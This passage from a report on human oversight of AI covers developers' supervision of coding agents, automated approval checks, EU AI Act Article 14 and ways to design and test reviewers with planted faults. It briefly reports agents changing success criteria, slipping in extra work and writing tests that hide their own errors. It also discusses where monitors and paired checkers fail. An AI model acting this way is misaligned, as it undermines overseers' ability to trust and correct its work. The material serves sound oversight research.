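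This evidence fits poorly with Anthropic's description of experienced users as watching the agent and stepping in. However, the interviews took place earlier, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. In the later survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers for about 40 minutes each as they worked on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervised their agents. The developers distinguished monitoring from waiting. Some checked intermittently, reading the agent's output for a while, turning to something else and coming back later. In the meantime, one planned the next job, and another sometimes watched YouTube. A developer who calls this "watching" may be describing the habit accurately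 but still miss what happens while they are away.

### Shortcuts in reviewing the result

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also took four shortcuts when reviewing finished work:

- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming it had followed the plan.
- They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
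- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The researchers regard these adjustments as necessary because agents produce more output than anyone can read, much like the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off that Hollnagel described. How well each one works depends on what the developer uses in place of a full review.

Passing tests are good evidence that code works if someone wrote them carefully from the requirements, but much weaker evidence if the agent wrote both the code and the tests. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days, and the agent writes code that counts only working days. The code will accept returns that are nearly two weeks late, and a test with the same mistake will pass. Several developers recognised that relying on tests instead of reading the code is only as good as the tests. One was willing to ignore the code entirely, but only if people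 took full responsibility for the tests.

Judging an agent's work by its plan fails whenever the agent departs from the plan. Park and colleagues analysed Reddit discussions in which developers described agents that changed the criteria for success or slipped in extra work.

Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the riskiest shortcut, because developers relax their supervision where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and thinking they "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

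Developers also checked the agents' work more closely when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of software that other teams relied on, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, but a larger survey gives some reason to doubt that most people do it.

### Careful about code, less careful about actions

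Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how carefully they reviewed their agent's code and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

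The 61% sounds more alarming than the figures for individual types of action. The share of developers who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought can also be reasonable. The finding shows that developers who are careful about code aren't necessarily careful about actions, but not how many of the approvals were mistakes.

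The habit of inspecting diffs did carry over. Developers who inspected them were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems, without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. However, they tested many such combinations, and also found, oddly, that people who consulted documentation were more likely to approve the reading of sensitive files without a close look.

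How much freedom developers gave the agent depended more on the developer than on the task. Consistent differences between people accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing, planning and security work. Developers who gave the agent more freedom also tended to check its requests less closely, and they were no more likely to compensate with other safeguards.

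Developers who knew about the dangers of coding agents tended to supervise them less closely. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

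These results don't show that awareness of incidents makes developers careless, because Wu and colleagues questioned everyone only once and can't tell which came first. Developers who approve requests freely may run into more incidents and so know more about them. Others may have moved their attention from approving requests to watching the agent.

The survey has other weaknesses. Respondents may not remember how closely they looked at a request last month, and may be reluctant to admit that they didn't look. The survey also didn't ask which actions respondents had approved in advance through their settings.

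The researchers screened out an unusually large share of responses. Of the 583 they received, they removed 122 for problems such as duplicates and failed attention checks, 251 because the person had finished in under 13 minutes, and seven more after reading them individually. The time limit excluded about two-thirds of the social media and referral responses that had passed the first checks. Some filtering was unavoidable, since bots can now complete surveys, but it may also have removed quick, impatient people who supervise agents the same way. The main results pointed in the same direction among the 79 people recruited through a paid survey service, none of whom the time limit excluded.

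### Less work, but tiring supervision

Of the developers surveyed, 83% said agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. The hardest activities included understanding code they hadn't written and keeping track of changes across files and sessions. This fits Bainbridge's argument that automation removes the easy parts of a job and leaves the hard ones.

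Half of the developers said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who did this more often tended to find approval requests and other interruptions more demanding, though the link was weak. They may accept such code because supervision tires them, or accepting it may make later supervision more tiring.

Developers don't generally want to be consulted about everything. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 21 engineers. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two others wanted to hear from it only when something was risky or unexpected. The engineers' most common worry, shared by 13, was a subtle bug that would pass review. Having the agent ask permission to run commands more often would do little to address such bugs.

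Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom. In two-thirds of the 175 answers, developers asked for more reliable work, and in 59% they asked for at least one of three other things: limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing and why, or a way to undo its mistakes. One respondent named all three and wanted it to be hard for the agent to cause "a large, silent failure". These answers suggest that many developers would rather limit the damage than inspect every step, though what people ask for in a survey may not make them safer.

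### Handing the checking to other agents

Developers also save attention by delegating supervision to other agents. Park and colleagues looked for examples in 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. Some developers had one agent review another's code and return it for correction until the reviewer found no more problems. Others chose reviewing agents from different companies, hoping they would miss different problems, or ran separate reviews for security, gaps in the tests and needless complexity.

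They also used hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points. One ran the most relevant test after every edit and reported any failure before the agent could build on the mistake. Unlike a written instruction, which an agent may overlook, a hook always runs, but someone still has to choose the right test.

Some developers shared the work of supervision with automated tools. One developer built a link that passed messages between two agents but froze and alerted him if anything strange happened. Others read the code only after several rounds of automated review had removed the obvious faults.

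The developers kept some tasks for themselves, including small changes that were quicker to make than to explain, and difficult decisions about how a whole system should fit together. One developer periodically rewrote a risky piece of code without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". This resembles the manual practice Bainbridge recommended for plant operators.

These examples show what is possible, but they may not be typical, because the researchers chose the threads with the most discussion of supervision, which probably favours enthusiasts. The researchers also didn't measure whether any arrangement led to better software.

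On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, an automated check, rather than the user, decides whether each action is safe enough to run. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Because many users will keep the default, a high rate of automatic approval after that date is weak evidence of what they prefer.

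In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their approval would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. These results strongly support delegating approval of such commands to the automated check, but the case is weaker where the danger depends on information the check doesn't have, such as a colleague's plan to use a database that afternoon.

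Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer, uninterrupted runs. It reports that its safety system flagged some real sessions, and that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. An independent trial that assigned the mode at random would be more convincing.

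### Which adjustments weaken the check

An adjustment saves attention safely if another check covers the danger that the old one covered. The table applies this to five common adjustments.

| Adjustment | Saves attention when | Weakens the check when | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving some actions in advance | They are harmless or easy to undo | The permission is broader than the developer realises | What the agent later did under that permission |
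| Watching instead of approving | Someone is watching and trouble develops slowly | They are elsewhere, or the harm is immediate | Time between a mistake and the interruption |
| Planning more and reviewing less | The agent keeps to the plan | It departs from the plan and nobody notices | Departures that developers missed |
| Relying on tests | The tests come from the requirements | The agent's misunderstanding affects both tests and code | Faults found later in code that passed |
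| Using agents as reviewers | They catch what the developer tends to miss | The developer stops looking for faults that they miss too | Faults that only the developer caught |

Many developers already give coding agents overly broad permissions. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Many of these rules let it run any program in a language such as Python, so in practice it could do almost anything.

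Usage records can show how often developers approve or interrupt an agent's actions, but not what they failed to notice. To measure that, researchers need to know where the mistakes are. With developers' consent, they could occasionally insert a fake dangerous request or a harmless fault into real work, as the testing firm did in its experiment. They could also randomly vary how many routine requests each developer receives, and follow the same people for several months.

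Wu and colleagues suggest testing whether people review requests less closely if they receive more of them or if they also watch the agent. If developers who receive fewer requests catch more of the dangerous ones, dropping the routine requests has left them more attention for the dangerous ones. Otherwise, it has saved them time without improving the check.

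## How to design oversight around what overseers do

Developers can mostly decide how closely to supervise a coding agent. In the European Union, organisations will have less freedom with AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help diagnose patients. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of these systems. It describes in some detail what overseers must be able to do, but includes little about the conditions they will work in.

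### What Article 14 requires

Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page has five paragraphs:

- Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.
- The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee.
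- Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
- Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. They must understand the system well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies; stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output; interpret the output correctly; override it or decide not to use the system; and intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.
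- If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the deployer can't act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

None of this applies yet, because amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, a month before they were due to start. The amendments left the core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products such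 as medical devices. A coding agent that builds an online shop would normally fall under neither.

In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines that cover only which AI systems count as high-risk, with guidance on compliance to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). Until then, organisations can turn to national guides such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" under the Commission's draft, so a company can't escape the rules by adding a reviewer.

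### Time, knowledge and authority

Article 14 covers knowledge most thoroughly, since three of the five abilities it lists concern understanding the system or its output. But it only requires the provider to make this understanding possible. An overseer's actual understanding depends on whom the deployer chooses and how the deployer trains them, so Article 26 requires deployers to assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

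In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) argue that current regulations assume people can already oversee AI, and that the regulations provide no way to develop this ability. They want schools, professional courses and adult education to teach it. Their paper is conceptual, so it can't show whether such teaching helps anyone catch errors.

Knowing about a bias may not remove it either. Fischhoff's warnings didn't eliminate hindsight bias, and automation bias may be just as persistent. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. For example, a provider can add an on-screen warning about automation bias, but the deployer sets the overseer's daily caseload.

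An overseer's authority can also be weaker than it looks. She may have the right to override any output, but if her manager questions every override and never questions an approval, she will learn to approve outputs rather than override them.

The biggest gap is time, because Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum caseload. A court might read "support" in Article 26 to include enough time, but an employer can read it more narrowly.

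### Two warnings about relying on an overseer

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
2. Research suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They miss bad advice, override good advice and add biases of their own.
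3. The condition therefore gives the public little protection, but it makes the algorithm easier to justify and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit both claims to democratic review.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who later studied Duke's sepsis nurses, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

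In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and the National Transportation Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The idea of a crumple zone can obscure the fact that she neglected a real duty. But Uber had given her a long, quiet watching task of the kind that people do badly.

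The second step of Green's argument is the easiest to dispute, because people sometimes oversee algorithms well. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at an American child welfare hotline where a software fault had caused some risk scores to be displayed wrongly. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information about each family, which probably helped.

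*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sarah Sterz and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general reply, arguing that an overseer is effective only if she has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions and the right intentions. On this view, some of these conditions were missing in the failures Green cites. That reasoning could excuse any failure, but an organisation can check most of the conditions before it starts using a system.

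Despite these replies, Green's conclusion still applies wherever nobody has checked whether the oversight works. It supports asking for evidence that a particular arrangement works, which good oversight could provide.

### Three hundred requests in six hours

Suppose a city office uses an AI system to look for mistakes in housing benefit payments. The system can't change a payment itself, so it sends each proposed change to a reviewer. She has six hours to review 300 requests, or 72 seconds for each. A proper check takes three minutes, so she can do only 120. Six of the requests are harmful because they would wrongly cut someone's payment, and a proper check always catches them.

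| How she uses the six hours | Proper checks | Harmful requests caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Picks 120 at random | 120 | 2.4 |
| Follows a risk ranking that puts five of the six in the top 120 | 120 | 5 |
| Follows a risk ranking that puts one of the six in the top 120 | 120 | 1 |
| Looks at all 300 for 72 seconds and spots 30% of the harmful ones | 0 | 1.8 |

Reviewing every request, as in the last row, would look best in an audit because the log would contain a human review of each one. A 72-second review must catch more than 40% of the harmful requests to beat random selection, and more than 83% to beat the good ranking.

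A good ranking roughly doubles the number of mistakes the reviewer catches, but a bad one is worse than choosing at random. For example, the office might rank requests by the size of the change when the system's mistakes mostly affect small payments to people with irregular incomes. The reviewer would then find few mistakes and might conclude that the system was working well.

To guard against this, she can check the top 90 requests and use her other 30 checks on a random sample of the remaining 210. If the ranking fails so completely that all six harmful requests are among those 210, the sample will catch at least one on about 61% of days, giving her a clear warning within a week. The drawback depends on how well the ranking works. If it puts five harmful requests in the top 90, she still catches all five. If it puts one of them between 91st and 120th, she will usually miss that one.

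Whichever way she chooses, the office still has to decide what happens to the 180 requests she doesn't check. If they go through automatically, the harmful ones take effect. If they wait, the backlog grows by 180 a day. Ranking the requests makes the best use of her limited time, but checking them all properly would still take 15 hours, or three reviewers who are each busy 83% of the time.

### What people do with too much to check

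Twelve computer scientists and psychologists at German universities faced an even tighter limit in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). All had graded tests before. An AI system had marked two exercises with 41 answers each, and each participant had 20 minutes to oversee the marking, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They worked in four groups of three, over two sessions of two hours. After trying the task, they discussed what they needed and designed an interface on paper.

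Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. They soon realised they couldn't finish this way, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless. One said the layout of the answers had led them back into old grading habits.

The participants then looked for ways to choose which answers to check. Some wanted to check answers with zero or full marks, or unusual answers, because they expected the system to do worst on those. One group looked for students about to fail because of too few marks. Others picked whatever was easiest or most fun. These choices serve different goals, and nobody had told the participants which goal mattered most. One participant who focused on answers with full marks felt bad about only ever taking marks away, while another thought generous mistakes did students no harm.

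Faas and colleagues identified four needs from these discussions:

- Overseers need to know what their role is and who is responsible for the result.
- They need to understand what the AI can do and how it reaches its decisions.
- They want to contribute something meaningful.
- They want contact with colleagues and, in some cases, with the AI.

Two groups left the button for accepting or rejecting each mark out of their paper interfaces because it drew people back into grading. Every group added a way to sort or cluster answers. One invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other tutors, and another depicted the AI as a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared. The researchers note that a friendly character may make people less critical of the system.

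They combined these ideas with an existing theory of what makes work satisfying and produced twelve points for designers to consider, such as varied tasks, feedback on the effect of a correction and a manageable workload. They present these as prompts for reflection rather than rules. The participants had little experience with automated grading and tried it only once, and the study didn't test whether any of the interfaces helped people find more errors. Its best evidence is about how quickly capable people drop the task as designed and make up their own.

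### Building for those adjustments

A designer who expects overseers to adjust can make the safer adjustments easier. In the benefits office, the first step is to show how close the reviewer is to her limit. Her screen could show how many requests are waiting, how long the oldest has waited and how much time she has for each. A drop from three minutes to 72 seconds per request would warn of trouble much earlier than a complaint from a family that can't pay its rent. Managers need to see the same figures, because only they can add staff.

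The office also needs spare capacity and an agreed way to postpone work when reviewers are overloaded. If three reviewers are busy 83% of the time, a manager may be tempted to fill their remaining time with other work, so somebody has to protect it. The office can decide in advance which requests will wait on days when the spare time isn't enough. It could delay proposed cuts and continue the old payments, which protects tenants but costs the city money if the cuts were justified. Reviewers should be able to start postponing requests without asking permission. Waymo's overloaded remote staff show how long a backlog can build before someone higher up acts.

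Reversible and staged actions reduce the harm when a check fails. A cut could take effect two weeks after the office writes to the tenant, who may spot a mistake before it does damage. The office could also apply a new rule to 20 households before applying it to 2,000. Wu and colleagues found that many developers wanted similar protections before giving coding agents more freedom. But repaying the missing money doesn't help a family that has already lost its home, so decisions that could cause harm this hard to undo need a proper check every time.

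Most approval screens let the reviewer answer only yes or no, which gives her very little of what Ashby called variety. She could do more if she could correct one figure, ask the tenant for a missing document, pass the case to a specialist or tell the system to leave a whole group of cases alone. She also needs a stop button that, as Article 14 requires, halts the system in a safe state. If stopping this system also froze payments, thousands of people might miss their rent, so the safe state here is to keep paying the last approved amount. Each extra option takes time to learn, so the office should add those that reviewers already improvise, such as phoning a tenant.

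Managers can only support adjustments they know about. The software can automatically record how long each check took and which documents the reviewer opened. It could also let her mark a check as shortened and give a reason. At ten seconds each, doing this for all 120 of her checks would take 20 minutes, enough time for nearly seven more checks, so she should mark only the shortened ones. She will mark them honestly only if managers use the records to fix the workload and not to discipline her for shortening checks. This protection shouldn't extend to someone who claims to have checked a case she hasn't opened.

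People need practice to stay skilled, as Bainbridge argued. The reviewer could decide a few cases each day before she sees the system's proposal. If each case takes ten minutes, six would take an hour, in which she could otherwise do 20 ordinary checks. The office could also use these cases to measure how well she judges without help, which it needs to know because practice may not be enough to maintain her skill, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests.

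### Dividing the work of oversight

A reviewer can't repair a faulty ranking by overriding individual requests. Someone has to look across thousands of cases and change the system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present a framework that separates a task from its oversight, and they suggest at least three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs. In systemic oversight, developers or managers look for patterns and redesign or retrain the system. In compliance oversight, someone enforces the law and contracts.

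People in each layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They can also pass problems to another layer. In one of the framework's examples, a radiologist overrides a wrong result from an AI scan reader, a safety officer notices that such results are becoming more common, and a committee restricts the software to certain groups of patients.

The framework lists three preconditions for successful monitoring and two for successful intervention. The table applies them to the benefits office.

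| Precondition | Question to ask about the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Information is available | Can she see the tenant's documents, or only the system's summary? |
| She can detect it | Will she notice one missing payslip on a crowded screen? |
| She can interpret it | Does she know how often the system is wrong when it reports high confidence? |
| She is able to act | Does she have the authority, skill and willingness to refuse a request? |
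| The action is feasible | Is there time to refuse it before the payment changes? |

Gaube and her colleagues also wrote a template for documenting all this and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The same could happen under Article 14's rule that two people separately confirm a biometric match. Separation matters because the second person may hardly look if she can see that the first has already agreed.

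These trials show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but not that it prevents harm, which is Gaube and colleagues' own definition of effective oversight.

### Testing oversight in use

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of how well people oversee a system in practice. A checklist can confirm that the benefits office has a stop button and a trained reviewer, but not whether she notices harmful requests when she has 72 seconds for each.

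Planted faults can measure this. Airport security already does this with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The benefits office could add invented harmful requests to the queue and block them from taking effect if the reviewer approves them. It would need quite a few to estimate her catch rate precisely. If she caught eight out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. If she caught 40 out of 50, the range would narrow to between 67% and 89%.

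The office should spread the faults over several weeks, because a reviewer who meets one every few minutes will start looking for them. It should copy the kinds of mistake the system really makes, and include some among the requests ranked last. It also has to count how often the reviewer refuses harmless requests, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every fault.

Good performance on an ordinary day is little evidence of how a system will perform on a bad one, as Waymo found in the San Francisco blackout. The office could test a surge by doubling the number of requests for an hour, using old cases so that no tenant has to wait. The planted faults would show whether the reviewer misses more during the surge, and the timings would show whether she sheds load at the agreed point or shortens her checks first.

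Neither test shows why the reviewer does what she does. To learn that, someone has to watch whole shifts, including the last hour, when she is tired. An observer might notice that she opens a second program to find a tenant's rent because the system's figure is often out of date. Under Article 14, a provider can specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, but these describe work as imagined. Observers can see how far the real work differs, and the provider needs that information as much as the office does.

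Staff should know in general that the office tests reviewers by planting faults. The office should use the results to judge the oversight arrangement rather than individual reviewers, because a reviewer who fears for her job has a reason to warn colleagues whenever she spots a planted fault.

### Bad judgement, fast agents and shared faults

Overseers with more discretion can also make more bad judgments. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 12 of the wrong ones but overturns 2% of the right ones creates about 20 new errors, so the total rises from 20 to about 28. Overseers may also follow their own idea of what matters, as the participants in the grading study did.

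This is a good reason to limit discretion where either kind of mistake does serious harm, for instance by requiring a second opinion before a reviewer overrides the system. It is a weaker reason to remove discretion, because a reviewer who can never override the system corrects none of the 20. The office can tell which problem it has by counting both kinds of mistake in its tests.

Speed is a harder problem. If an AI agent asks for approval every 30 seconds, it makes 120 requests an hour. A person who needs three minutes for each can answer 20, so one agent would need six reviewers and a hundred agents would need 600. No improvement to the screen will make reviewers fast enough to keep up. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many agents interact, and that such systems may also need limits set before deployment.

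People can still choose those limits, watch for patterns and stop the system, and Article 14 doesn't require them to approve every action. The risk then depends on how much damage the agents can do before someone notices. Suppose agents in the benefits office could change 200 payments an hour by up to €50 each, and a person checked the overall pattern every two hours. Up to €20,000 could go to the wrong people between checks. A cap of €1,000 an hour would reduce this to €2,000. If the office can't find a limit that keeps the possible harm acceptable, it should slow the agents down or not use them for that task.

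The office could also have another AI system check the requests, since software can keep up. If two checkers each miss 10 of 100 faults and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would miss about one. But if they learned from similar data, the second might miss eight of the same ten. The materials used by the computer science groups in the grading study carried a similar risk, because one AI model had both written the students' answers and marked them. If the model interpreted an exercise incorrectly, it could give full marks to its own wrong answer.

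People can also miss the same faults as an automated checker. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated check caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. A second checker adds most when it has information that the first one lacks, such as from a phone call to the tenant. Before relying on any pair of checkers, the office should give both the same planted faults and count how many both miss.
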